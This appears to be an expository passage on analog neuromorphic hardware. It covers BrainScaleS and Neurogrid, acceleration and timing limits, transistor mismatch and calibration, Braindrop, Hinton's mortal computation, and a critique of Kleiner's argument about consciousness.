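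In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) took a standard model of a patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and cut it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to run it on the wafer. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the missing input, lengthened the synaptic time constants, and replaced the random spikes from outside the patch with a constant drive. The distributions of firing rates on the wafer were comparable to those in NEST, a widely used simulation program.

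However, NEST was running the altered model, so the agreement is only weak evidence about the original patch of cortex. In a different random network, the wafer's behavior diverged from the simulation at average firing rates above 50 spikes per second, because the synaptic input circuits reached their limits. The commissioning report for the wafer system, *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), describes a larger run with a chain of about 19,000 neurons, still only about a tenth of the number of neuron circuits on a wafer.

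BrainScaleS-2 is still being used and developed. Stradmann, Ilmberger and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing*, describe its conversion from a laboratory setup into a shared facility. Researchers can use it free over the internet through EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure, according to Heidelberg University's *BrainScaleS* page. Scaling up has gone more slowly than planned. In 2020, Schemmel and colleagues planned a version that would extend experiments across several hundred wafers. Vogginger and Mayr report that, as of October 2026, BrainScaleS-2 had not reached the scale of a single wafer.

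The latest proposal would replace the single large piece of silicon with a grid of small routing chips, each attached to a BrainScaleS-2 chip. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) describe it in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*. Its addressing scheme would support at least 1,024 chips, but they have so far tested the design only in simulation.

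### Neurogrid's shared synapses

In *Neurogrid*, Benjamin and colleagues (2014) explain their machine through three design choices. They divide a neuron into its cell body (the soma), dendrites, synapses, and the branches of its axon, the output fibre. One choice is whether each neuron has its own circuit for each part or shares circuits with other neurons. The Stanford group gave every neuron its own soma circuit and shared the rest, because this allowed the most connections.

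To save energy, Neurogrid's designers used analog circuits for everything except the axon branches, which are digital. They linked the chips in a tree rather than a mesh because a tree could carry more spikes per second. In a mesh, each chip passes messages to its neighbours until they arrive, while in a tree, a message travels up to a branching point and then down towards its targets. Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Neurogrid simulates cortical cell-types, active dendrites, and top-down attention*, add that a tree can copy a message close to its destinations, so fewer copies have to travel the whole way.

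When a Neurogrid neuron fires, its address goes to a memory on a separate circuit board. The memory supplies the positions of the target columns, groups of neurons that occupy the same place on several chips. The tree carries each position to all the chips representing the column's area of cortex, and a smaller memory on each chip filters out unwanted copies.

At the target position, a synapse circuit switches on a conductance for a fixed time and then lets it decay. The resulting signal spreads through a grid of transistors that act as resistors, and weakens exponentially with distance. The grid represents the overlapping dendrites of nearby neurons. The current that reaches each neuron charges its capacitor. Near the threshold, a feedback current dominates, as in AdEx, but here it grows with the square of the voltage. The neuron then fires, resets and sends out its own address.

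Suppose the memory lists ten target columns for a spike, which affects five layers of neurons in each column and reaches a hundred neighbours in each layer. That one spike makes 10 × 5 × 100 = 5,000 connections, although the machine has far fewer than 5,000 separate synapse circuits for it. However, neighbours on the grid receive the same signal at strengths that depend on their distance, so a user cannot set each of the hundred connections independently. BrainScaleS-2, by contrast, gives each of its 131,072 synapses its own weight.

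Neurogrid runs slightly more than a million neurons in real time on about 3 watts, using 16 chips with 65,536 neurons each. In one demonstration, a million inhibitory neurons with 8 billion connections fell into a common rhythm of 3.7 cycles per second, although each neuron inhibited only nearby neurons. According to the 2021 retrospective, Neurogrid used about 1/1,800 as much energy per synaptic event as a graphics processor, though the two ran different networks.

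The retrospective also describes models of smaller parts of the brain. Neurogrid's ion-channel circuits have the S-shaped activation and bell-shaped time constant that Hynna and Boahen had reproduced in silicon. The researchers used these circuits to imitate four types of cortical neuron: one fires fast and steadily, one slows down, one starts with a burst, and one bursts repeatedly. They also reproduced two effects in dendrites. In one, the response suddenly doubles once an input passes a certain strength. In the other, an input has more effect if it coincides with a spike travelling back from the soma. The researchers chose the settings that best fitted recordings from living cells, so the close match shows mainly that the circuit is versatile.

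In their model of attention, differences between the silicon neurons produced a gradual response that they had not built in. The model linked a frontal area of the cortex to a visual area through NMDA receptors, channels that open only when a chemical signal arrives and the local voltage is already high. If the neurons were identical, all these channels would open at the same strength of visual input, and the visual area's activity would jump. But manufacturing differences made the strength of the ordinary excitatory synapses vary by about 26%, so the channels opened at a different input in each neuron and the average activity rose gradually. Feedback from the frontal area made the rise steeper, much as attention does in recordings from monkeys.

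Neurogrid appears to have been discontinued. A community directory of neuromorphic hardware lists it, under *NeuroGrid (BrainDrop)*, as "End Of Life". Boahen's group, the Brains in Silicon Lab, is still active, and its *Open Positions* page advertises work on computing with dendrites.

### The digital parts of an analog network

Pehle and colleagues write that while a network runs on BrainScaleS-2, "no differential equation gets solved". This is true of the neurons, but much of the rest is digital. Spikes travel as addresses, and each synapse stores its sender's address and its own weight in six-bit memories. The chip also converts digitally stored values into the voltages and bias currents that tune each neuron, and refreshes them. Neurogrid also sends spikes as addresses, and looks up their targets in tables in memory.

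Digital spikes weaken the claim of physical emulation less than one might expect. The AdEx model, like the leaky one, represents a spike only by its sender and time, so sending it as a message doesn't involve calculating any of the model's continuous variables. The time usually isn't encoded as a number either. In Heinemann and Schemmel's work, spikes carry no time information, and each takes effect when it arrives. Within a BrainScaleS-2 chip, the main loss is that the 125-megahertz clock shifts spikes to the nearest step of 8 ns, which corresponds to 8 µs in a brain. The multi-chip system also attaches time stamps to spikes on some of its links and uses a buffer to even out delays, so a spike's timing is stored as a number for part of its journey.

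The chip always identifies the neuron that sent a spike by a pattern of bits, called an address, whereas a brain distinguishes senders by the fibres their spikes travel along. If an engineer swapped two addresses everywhere they occurred, the network would behave as before. The AdEx equations specify which neurons receive a spike but not how it gets there, so a network of addresses can physically emulate the model, though it does not copy the brain's wiring.

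Sharing the lines also creates interactions that the model lacks. A row of synapses accepts one spike every 8 ns. If all 64 neurons that use the row fired at once, the last spike would arrive at least half a microsecond after the first, equivalent to half a millisecond in a brain. Neurons with no connection between them can therefore delay each other's spikes, and under heavy traffic some spikes are lost. Heinemann and Schemmel defend tolerating small losses by noting that real synapses are unreliable too. But a loss caused by a crowded line depends on what the other neurons are doing, so it poorly imitates a synapse that fails at random.

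Stored weights matter little as long as they stay fixed. A fixed weight is a constant in the equations, and the stored number sets the size of a real current. The chip allows 64 possible values for each weight, much as a box of resistors limits the choice of resistance.

Learning is different because the weights become variables. On BrainScaleS-2, an analog sensor in each synapse measures how closely the sender's and receiver's spikes follow one another. A converter turns the measurement into a number, and one of two small processors uses it to calculate a new weight, which it writes back into the synapse's memory. If the model has an equation for how weights change, the processor solves it numerically. BrainScaleS-1 had a learning rule built into its circuits. Schemmel and colleagues came to regard this as too inflexible, so the Heidelberg group chose to use a program, which can apply almost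 any rule.

This can put an important part of a model on the digital side. Pehle and colleagues used the chip to emulate a circuit that lets a bee find its way home. The processor calculated a virtual bee's flight and what it sensed, and the analog neurons steered. The bee wandered off, flew back and circled its nest in 200 ms, or 200 seconds of biological time. To get back, it needed a running record of its distance and direction from the nest. The neurons that kept this record relied on changing synaptic weights, and the processor calculated the changes.

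## How a circuit runs a neuron's equations faster than biology

The virtual bee's 200 seconds of flight took 200 ms because the neurons on BrainScaleS-2 run about a thousand times faster than living ones. A faster processor speeds up a numerical simulation by completing its steps sooner. A silicon neuron has no steps, so its speed depends on the sizes of its capacitors and currents.

### One curve at two speeds

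With an input current I, the equation for a leaky membrane is

C dV/dt = g(E − V) + I

Dividing both sides by g turns the left-hand side into τ dV/dt, where τ is the time constant C/g. Now count time in units of τ instead of seconds, so that s = t/τ. The equation becomes

dV/ds = E − V + I/g

The equation no longer contains C, and g appears only in I/g. This ratio is a voltage, the distance above rest at which the membrane would settle if the current stayed constant. So two membranes with the same E, the same starting voltage and the same I/g at every value of s trace the same curve of voltage against s. They differ only in how many seconds one unit of s lasts.

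A neuron with a capacitance of 200 picofarads (pF) and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS) has a time constant of 20 ms. A circuit with 2 pF and 100 nS has a time constant of 20 µs, so it runs 1,000 times faster. The smaller capacitor contributes a factor of 100 and the larger conductance a factor of 10. Holding the membrane 10 mV above rest takes 100 picoamperes in the neuron and 1 nanoampere in the circuit. If these currents switch on suddenly, the voltage rises by 6.3 mV in 20 ms in the neuron and in 20 µs in the circuit.

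Small capacitors save space on a chip, and they make high speed easier to build than biological speed. To slow the 2 pF circuit down to 20 ms, a designer would need a conductance of 0.1 nS, and a voltage 10 mV from rest would then drive a current of only one picoampere. Subthreshold transistors can supply such tiny currents. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues explain in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2019) that BrainScaleS-2 instead uses the faster behaviour of transistors above threshold. Schemmel reports that accelerated analog systems have run 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than biology. Users can change a given chip's speed somewhat by adjusting the conductances. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that users can lower BrainScaleS-2's default speed-up of 1,000 within the range of its circuits.

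### What has to speed up together

A network has many time constants, and its behaviour depends on their ratios. In the AdEx model, for example, changing the unit of time doesn't remove τw/τ, the ratio of the adaptation time constant to the membrane time constant, from the equation for adaptation. If adaptation fades ten times more slowly than the membrane voltage in the neuron, it must do so in the circuit too. The following values are illustrative.

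| Quantity | Living neuron | Circuit at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane time constant | 20 ms | 20 µs |
| Decay of a synaptic current | 5 ms | 5 µs |
| Decay of adaptation | 200 ms | 200 µs |
| Refractory time, when the neuron cannot fire again | 2 ms | 2 µs |
| Travel time of a spike | 1 ms | 1 µs |
| Rate of input spikes | 10 per second | 10,000 per second |
| Fading of a learned weight | 1% per hour | 1% per 3.6 seconds |

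A learning rule that changes a weight by a fixed amount for each pair of spikes speeds up automatically, because the pairs come more often. But the window within which two spikes count as a pair has to shrink. A rule that changes weights at a certain rate per second must run a thousand times faster.

Getting just one of these times wrong can change what a network does. Suppose an outside signal reaches neurons A and B at the same moment. A fires at once, but B's voltage rises by only 6 mV, and its threshold is 10 mV above rest. A's spike reaches B after a delay and adds another 6 mV. With a delay of 1 ms and a time constant of 20 ms, 5.7 mV of the first rise remains when the spike arrives, so the total is 11.7 mV and B fires.

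In a circuit a thousand times faster, the delay should be 1 µs. If it is 20 µs, only 2.2 mV of the first rise remains when A's spike arrives. B then reaches only 8.2 mV and does not fire, even though every other part of the circuit runs at the right speed. On the biological time scale, B fires only if the delay is shorter than about 8 ms.

This limits the acceleration when the delay comes from the wiring. Spikes take up to 1.3 µs to travel between BrainScaleS-2 chips, however fast the neurons run. At an acceleration factor of 1,000, a 1.3 µs delay corresponds to 1.3 ms of biological time, and B fires. Above a factor of about 6,200, the same delay corresponds to more than 8 ms, and B would no longer fire.

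### Limits that stay in ordinary time

BrainScaleS-1, which runs 10,000 times faster than biology, comes closer to these limits. In *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, Vogginger, Thanasoulis and colleagues (2026) measured the links that carry spikes to the wafer and found that a spike took 230 ns to arrive, or 2.3 ms in biological time. An experimenter can cancel a constant delay by sending prepared input early, but this doesn't work for spikes that the network produces during the run.

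Each link can pass one spike every 56 ns, or about 1,800 spikes per biological second for a chip with 512 neurons. If every neuron had its own outside input, each input could average only 3.5 spikes per second. When spikes were randomly timed, some began to get lost at about 1,600 per second, because they sometimes arrived in bunches that overflowed the buffer. At 1,000 per second none were lost, but queueing still made the intervals between spikes noticeably more regular than the experimenters had specified. If the neurons ran 1,000 times faster than biology instead of 10,000, the same link would carry ten times as many spikes per biological second.

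Ordinary network cables are also too slow to supply the input during a run, so the system loads it into memory beforehand. Vogginger and colleagues calculate that the memory for one group of eight chips can supply 1,000 inputs at 10 spikes per second for three and a half hours of biological time, which the chips simulate in 1.3 seconds.

A slow link would only make a digital simulation take longer, because each processor can wait for the spikes it needs before calculating the next step. Analog neurons keep changing while a spike is delayed, so Heinemann and Schemmel expect a large BrainScaleS-2 system to drop spikes held up by congestion, since they would arrive at the wrong time anyway.

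Thermal noise doesn't scale simply with speed either. The random motion of charges in a plain resistor makes the voltage on a connected capacitor fluctuate by about √(kT/C), which is 4.5 µV for the 200 pF membrane and 45 µV for the 2 pF circuit. Shrinking the capacitor therefore makes a circuit noisier, whereas speeding it up with a larger conductance doesn't change the size of the fluctuations. Even 45 µV is tiny compared with the 10 mV between rest and threshold in the example, but on a real chip, amplifiers add their own noise, neighbouring wires interfere with one another, and stored settings drift. Wunderlich and colleagues found that the same input could produce different numbers of spikes in different trials.

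### Giving a fast network a body

Sensors and muscles work in ordinary time. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second delivers one every 33 ms, which equals 33 seconds of biological time in a network running a thousand times faster than biology. Researchers have either simulated the body and its surroundings at the same speed as the neurons or built machines fast enough to keep up.

In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation*, Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) sped up the bee's simulated body and surroundings by the same factor as the neurons, because otherwise the brain and body would act on different time scales. The chip's digital processor had to update the bee every 100 µs and send spikes as often as every 10 µs. A complete update took longer than the gap between two spikes, so the programmers split it into three parts and sent spikes between them.

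They also used the speed to improve the network by artificial evolution. In each of 320 generations, 15 bees with slightly different synaptic weights flew out and tried to return. The bees' average miss fell from 4.9% to 1.0% of the typical outward distance. The whole experiment, with its 4,800 flights, took 32 minutes, compared with more than 11 days at biological speed. Real-time hardware would have needed 17.8 hours even if it flew all 15 bees at once, because each generation depended on the one before. The flights lasted 200 ms each, or 16 minutes in total, so set-up and data transfer probably took much of the remaining time.

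Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2020) built a physical robot called PlayPen, in which two motors move a light sensor across a screen, for *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture*. They had to make the moving parts as light and simple as possible. Possible tasks include following a moving dot, but they give no results for these tasks.

In *Closing the loop*, Stradmann and Schemmel (2024) used six silicon neurons to control an electric motor. A sensor measured the motor's angle, a small processor turned the angle into spikes, and the neurons' output spikes switched the current in the motor's coils. A spike could leave the chip, pass through the interface and return in 1.2 µs, well below the neurons' time constant of 20 µs. They trained the network to copy a conventional controller, and the trained network kept the motor turning.

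The researchers cite motors that turn more than 10,000 times a minute, or once every 6 ms, as a reason to want such fast neurons. However, the motor they used has a nominal speed of 205 turns a minute, so one turn lasts almost 15,000 times the neurons' membrane time constant of 20 µs. The experiment shows that the connection works, but it hardly tests the speed. It also uses the acceleration differently, because the network runs in real time and its 20 µs don't represent a longer period in an animal's life.

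### Pausing, storing and waiting

A programmer can stop a simulation, save every neuron's numbers and resume a year later from exactly the same state. In the 2 pF circuit, however, a voltage 10 mV above rest decays to far less than the thermal noise after one millisecond (50 time constants) without input.

Some of an analog network's state survives when a run stops. BrainScaleS-2 keeps its synaptic weights in digital memory, so an experimenter can start a new run with the learned weights. The chip can also measure its membrane voltages and store them as numbers. But to resume from the middle of a run, the experimenter would have to recharge every membrane, synaptic line and adaptation capacitor to its recorded voltage at the same moment.

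Activity can persist even though the capacitors leak, because neurons can keep exciting one another. Vogginger and colleagues cite an experiment on BrainScaleS-1 in which the neurons were still firing an hour after the last input. At 10,000 times biological speed, that hour corresponds to more than a year of biological time. The circuit needed nothing to record its activity or trigger the next step, whereas a simulation would have stopped when its program ended.

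At this fixed rate, communication and set-up delays can also take up much of the total time. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) reports that exchanging a message with BrainScaleS-2 takes at least about 100 µs and completely reconfiguring it takes about 100 ms. If a researcher reconfigures the chip and then runs ten seconds of biological time, the run takes 10 ms and the whole procedure takes 110 ms, so the effective acceleration is about 90 times instead of 1,000. The system's software therefore chains several runs together after a single set-up.

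### Learning Pong in 2019

Wunderlich and colleagues made the best-known comparison between this kind of emulation and a software simulation. They trained an early BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. A ball bounced off three walls of a square field, and the network had to move a paddle along the open side to keep it under the ball.

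The researchers divided the field into 32 columns and gave each column one input and one neuron. Every input connected to every neuron with a random starting weight. In each round, the input for the ball's column sent 20 spikes, 10 µs apart, and the paddle then moved towards the column of the neuron that fired most often. The reward R was 1 if this was the ball's column, fell by 0.3 for each column of error, and was zero beyond three columns.

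After each round, the chip's digital processor changed the weights by

Δw = β(R − R̄)A

R̄ is the average of recent rewards for that ball position, and β sets the speed of learning. A is the synapse's record of how closely the neuron's spikes followed those of the input. A higher reward than usual strengthened the synapses that had helped the winning neuron to fire, and a lower one weakened them. The processor also calculated the game, so the whole experiment ran on the chip.

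The network learned by trial and error, which requires some variation in what it tries. Electrical noise on the chip supplied that variation. After 50,000 rounds, the network aimed well enough to catch the ball from 93% of positions. The researchers also simulated the same network in NEST on one core of an Intel desktop processor. Without noise, the simulated network never did better than chance. With artificial noise, it learned faster than the chip and played better, partly because its neurons were identical.

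| | BrainScaleS-2 prototype | NEST without noise | NEST with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network activity in one round (200 ms of biological time) | 0.22 ms | 1.2 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Learning and game in one round | 0.18 ms | about 50 ms | about 50 ms |
| Energy for one round | 23 µJ, everything included | at least 29 mJ, network only | 106 mJ, network only |

The 50,000 rounds took 25 seconds on the chip, including about 5 seconds of preparation, and 40 minutes in software. The chip was almost a hundred times faster overall, but nearly all of the software's time went into an unoptimised script for the learning rule. For the network activity alone, the chip was 5 to 20 times faster. The desktop processor was also much faster than biology, because it had only 32 neurons to calculate. Without noise, it simulated 200 ms of activity about 170 times faster than real time.

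The chip used less than a thousandth of the energy the simulation did, even though only its figure also covers learning and the game. The figures leave out the power used by the surrounding circuit board. The tiny network also suited the chip much better than the desktop processor. In each round, 20 spikes each went to 32 neurons, making 640 synaptic events (deliveries of one spike through one synapse), so the noise-free simulation used about 45 µJ per event. In 2022, researchers reported about 0.5 µJ per event for a large network simulated in NEST on newer processors.

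### Newer digital machines

That later figure appears in a table in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026). They simulated the full patch of cortex that the BrainScaleS-1 wafer could run only in a much smaller version. Their simulation ran 22.7 times faster than biology, a record for this model, on four Graphcore processors, which are digital chips sold for machine learning.

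Digital systems can now simulate large networks faster than real time. In 2019, Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues wrote in *Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper to the Pong experiment, that such systems generally reached real time at best for large networks. They were right that size matters. Most of the time in a large simulation goes into moving data, and adding processors can make this worse. When Schöfmann and colleagues used eight processors instead of four, the speed fell to at most 15.6 times that of biology.

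BrainScaleS-2 would still run the same patch a thousand times faster than biology if the patch fit on it. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that fitting it would take more than 2,000 chips, and the prototype that Ilmberger and Schemmel measured linked four. For now, analog emulation is faster for networks that fit on a few chips, but larger networks need digital machines. Small digital chips are also improving. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that a single SpiNNaker2 chip, the successor to Manchester's SpiNNaker, calculated each step of a network 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer processor or graphics card.

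The gap in energy has also narrowed. The Graphcore processors used 13 nanojoules per synaptic event. Dividing the 2019 prototype's 23 µJ by its 640 events gives 36 nanojoules, although this includes learning, the game and the fixed power of a chip with very few synapses. *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between two circuits designed for the same small network. The analog design needed 12.7 times less energy per spike than the digital one. The energy figures for both designs are estimates, and the analog one comes from a numerical simulation of the circuit.

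Living neurons are slower than analog circuits but much more energy-efficient. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found that an analog system was more efficient overall than ordinary processors, a graphics card and SpiNNaker, but that the brain was about 10,000 times more efficient than the analog system.

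## Differences between analog chips, and computations that die with their hardware

Two working digital chips of the same model give the same answer to the same program. But two analog neurons with the same design and settings will leak, adapt and fire at somewhat different rates because their transistors differ. Engineers call these fixed differences device mismatch. They make analog chips hard to program, and they have also led to an argument about consciousness.

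### Why identical transistors differ

A transistor's threshold voltage depends partly on the impurity atoms in the silicon under its gate. Manufacturers control the average density of these atoms but not where each one ends up, so the number under a particular gate varies by chance. If the average number is N, the typical deviation is √N, which is 10% of the average when N is 100 and 1% when N is 10,000.

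The number of atoms grows with the gate's area, so the stray charge they contribute grows with the square root of the area. The gate's capacitance grows with the area itself, which means that a given charge shifts the voltage less on a larger gate. Dividing charge by capacitance gives

σ = A / √(W × L)

where σ is the typical threshold difference between two neighbouring transistors, W and L are the gate's width and length, and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. This is Pelgrom's law, after Marcel Pelgrom, who published it with colleagues in 1989. Halving the mismatch takes four times the area. If transistors with gates of one square micrometre typically differ by 5 mV, those with a quarter of that area differ by 10 mV.

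Subthreshold current depends exponentially on voltage, so a threshold that is too low by ΔV multiplies the current by e^(κΔV/UT). With κ at 0.7 and UT at 25.7 mV (its value at 25 °C), a threshold 5 mV too low raises the current by about 15%, and one 10 mV too low raises it by about 31%. If that current sets a membrane's leak, a time constant meant to be 10 ms becomes 8.7 or 7.6 ms. Above threshold, the current grows only with the square of the excess voltage, so a transistor driven 300 mV past its threshold carries about 7% more current if the threshold is 10 mV too low.

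Low-power designs make the problem worse, as Neckar, Fok and colleagues (2018) explain in *Braindrop*. The transistors have to be small for many neuron circuits to fit on a chip. Because the circuits draw current all the time, the currents also have to be tiny, which puts the transistors in the exponential range. Digital circuits contain mismatched transistors too, but they only have to distinguish a high voltage from a low one, so an error of 10 mV rarely matters.

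### Drift and noise

Mismatch is a fixed pattern, so a neuron that leaks too fast today will also leak too fast tomorrow if the temperature is the same. Warming a transistor lowers its threshold voltage, often by around 1 mV per degree, so warming it by ten degrees can change a subthreshold current at least as much as a 10 mV mismatch does.

Noise varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, gave a BrainScaleS-2 neuron the same input several times with the same settings. The spikes lined up across runs at first and then drifted apart. With a second group of settings, the neuron usually spiked once, but it didn't spike at all in 4 of 100 runs. With a third, it spiked once in 24 runs and twice in the other 76.

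An engineer can measure a fixed error once and compensate for it. Handling drift requires new measurements or a steady temperature. Nobody can correct noise in advance, but averaging over many neurons or runs reduces its effect.

### Calibrating a neuron

Each BrainScaleS-2 neuron has its own digital settings, which are whole numbers from 0 to 1022. To calibrate a time constant, the software tries different settings, measures the decay each one produces and keeps the one that comes closest to the target. One neuron might need a setting of 400 and its neighbour 520 for the same 10 µs time constant. The resulting table of settings is useful only for the chip on which they were measured.

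This works when the experimenter knows which parameter values to aim for. Often, the experimenter instead starts with a recorded voltage trace and has to find settings that reproduce it. Kaiser and colleagues tried to infer seven AdEx settings at once, which have more than 10²¹ possible combinations. About 98% of 50,000 random trials were useless because they produced either no spikes or more than 40. The researchers trained a classifier to avoid unpromising settings, which raised the useful share from 2% to about 38%.

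They then ran 600,000 trials and trained a neural network to estimate, from a neuron's response, how probable different settings were. Each recording lasted 1.6 ms, for a total of 16 minutes. In one version, the network received twelve hand-picked features, such as the firing rate and the time of the first spike. The settings it found gave similar spikes, but the voltage between spikes often differed. A version that learned its own features from the whole trace followed the voltage more closely.

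Neither version determined all seven settings precisely. The amount of adaptation added by each spike remained uncertain over a broad range, and two settings that shape the start of a spike could partly compensate for each other. Kaiser and colleagues also found signs that the estimated probabilities were biased. Matching a neuron's response to one input therefore doesn't guarantee a match for a different input.

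Calibration cannot restore the synapses that are lost when software fits a network onto the BrainScaleS-1 wafer. Vogginger and Mayr estimated that their random networks with a 1% chance of connection should lose almost no synapses up to 13,216 neurons, but the software began losing them at about 6,000. With a 5% chance, the losses fell back to 20% at 14,000 neurons, because the larger network's routes were easier to assign. The wafer has only one in eight of the possible switches between its lines and its synapses. An analog flaw also contributes a little, because a synapse with a stored weight of zero still passes some current, so the designers reserve an address for switching synapses off. These limits come from the design, so two wafers share them even though their transistors differ.

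### Training with the chip in the loop

A network can also learn to compensate for flaws in its hardware. In chip-in-the-loop training, the chip runs the network, and a computer compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process. The chip's errors affect the output, so training corrects for them without anyone measuring each transistor.

The resulting weights suit one chip, and training can run only when that chip is available. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore built a numerical model of BrainScaleS-2's analog arithmetic. While building it, Klein noticed that the order of additions can affect the result on analog hardware, although it doesn't in ordinary arithmetic.

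Another approach adds random errors to a simulated network during training, so that it doesn't rely on exact values. Klein found this the most effective of several ways to make networks robust, but only when the errors in training resembled those on the hardware. Drift makes that hard to ensure, so Klein also varied the size of the errors during training.

### Braindrop

Braindrop, a Stanford chip with 4,096 neurons in 0.65 square millimetres, uses mismatch. Its user writes a differential equation and doesn't need to know about the circuits. The software measures how each neuron's firing rate depends on its input, then calculates weights for a group of neurons so that their combined output follows the required function.

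This would fail if the neurons were identical, because adding up copies of one curve, with any weights, only rescales that curve. Neurons that start firing at different inputs and rise at different rates provide different curves to combine, and mismatch creates this variety without extra circuitry. Neckar and colleagues showed the benefit of a larger group by approximating a test curve with 3, 8 and 30 of 1,024 measured neurons.

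Spare neurons also help offset the effects of temperature. Suppose that warming by one degree adds 2 spikes per second to one neuron's rate and 4 to another's. If their rates are weighted by 2 and −1, the changes cancel. A large group offers many sets of weights that give nearly the same function, and the software can choose one in which the effects of temperature largely cancel.

Two Braindrop chips can therefore run the same equation with different weights, because the software works out the weights separately for each chip. This requires a written equation, and a network that has learned from experience may have no description of what it computes other than its weights.

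### Hinton's mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving up the requirement that chips behave alike. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises the reasoning. Digital computers were built to do exactly what a person tells them, so every copy has to perform the same operations, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A machine can instead learn weights that suit the quirks of its own hardware. It could then use very low-power analog circuits, and manufacturers could tolerate more variation.

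Such a machine needs a learning method that works without knowing how every component responds. Backpropagation, the standard method, needs this knowledge because it works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight affected the error. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward pass. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data.

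But the learned weights are useful only on the hardware where they were learned. When that hardware fails, the knowledge is lost, so Hinton called the computation mortal. Digital computation is immortal in this sense because its weights can be used on another machine. In the 2023 lecture, Hinton stressed the advantages of immortality. Digital copies of a network can train on different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes, and backpropagation scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge.

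Designers of most analog AI hardware have since adopted a compromise. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that running a trained network can account for more than 90% of its total energy and cost, so designers mainly want analog chips for running networks, not training them. They train the network in software, copy the weights to the chip and fine-tune them there, repeating this if the weights drift. If the chip fails, the digital original survives and only the fine-tuning is lost.

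Two older methods, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning, come closer to Hinton's proposal. The circuit first settles with its outputs free, then settles again while the trainer pushes the outputs slightly towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its device in the two states. Those voltages already reflect the device's flaws, so Ulmann and colleagues say the flaws do not prevent reliable learning.

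### Passing knowledge on by teaching

Hinton suggested that a new analog computer could learn from an old one by imitating its outputs. Machine-learning engineers already do this with digital networks and call it distillation. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a network shown a picture of a dog gives a probability of 0.9 for a dog, 0.06 for a wolf, 0.02 for a fox and almost zero for a turtle. A student network trained on all these numbers also learns which animals look alike.

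This is still slow compared with copying. The 131,072 six-bit weights of a BrainScaleS-2 chip fit into less than 100 kilobytes. An answer that only names one of a thousand categories carries at most 10 bits, so it would take nearly 80,000 such answers to convey as much information. Giving a probability for each category conveys more, and the student doesn't need the teacher's exact weights, but it still needs many examples.

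Teaching can also change how a network reaches its answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, note that ordinary distillation treats the teacher's internal workings as a black box. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compared the language model GPT-2 with a student that has half as many layers. The mechanism for comparing years survived in rearranged form, but the one for working out which person a sentence refers to collapsed. The student's smaller size explains much of this, so a student chip as large as its teacher might keep more of the teacher's mechanisms. Even so, similar answers are weak evidence that the two work the same way inside.

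### Kleiner's argument about consciousness

Johannes Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, uses Hinton's distinction to argue against the idea that ordinary computer programs could be conscious. He starts from computational functionalism, the view that to be conscious is to carry out the right computation. On this view, all systems that can feel pain, for example, have some computation in common.

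Kleiner defines an immortal computation as one built from a set of reference computations, such as the basic instructions of a processor. Any system that can carry out an immortal computation must be able to carry out its reference computations. But some beings that can feel pain, probably including many animals, cannot carry out a processor's instructions, so the computation for pain cannot be a program. Programs can carry out every Turing computation, meaning every procedure that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can follow. So the computation for pain isn't a Turing computation either. Kleiner counts all immortal computations as Turing computations, and concludes that the computation for pain must be mortal.

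Kleiner's claim about reference computations is the doubtful step. A traffic-light controller, for example, can be wired to switch from green to yellow to red. A laptop can do the same by running a program built from instructions for loading, adding and comparing numbers. The controller is not programmable and cannot carry out those instructions. If Kleiner's claim is right, the controller and the laptop cannot be running the same computation.

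Kleiner could accept this, because the paper distinguishes a function, which only relates inputs to outputs, from the computation that produces it. But a program that imitates a Turing machine uses different basic steps from the machine it imitates. If different steps make a different computation, programs do not carry out every Turing computation, and the later part of the argument fails. If different steps can make the same computation, an animal might carry out the same computation as a program without being able to follow a processor's instructions. The argument therefore needs a strict standard of sameness at one point and a loose one at another. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, note that philosophers still disagree about when two physical processes carry out the same method.

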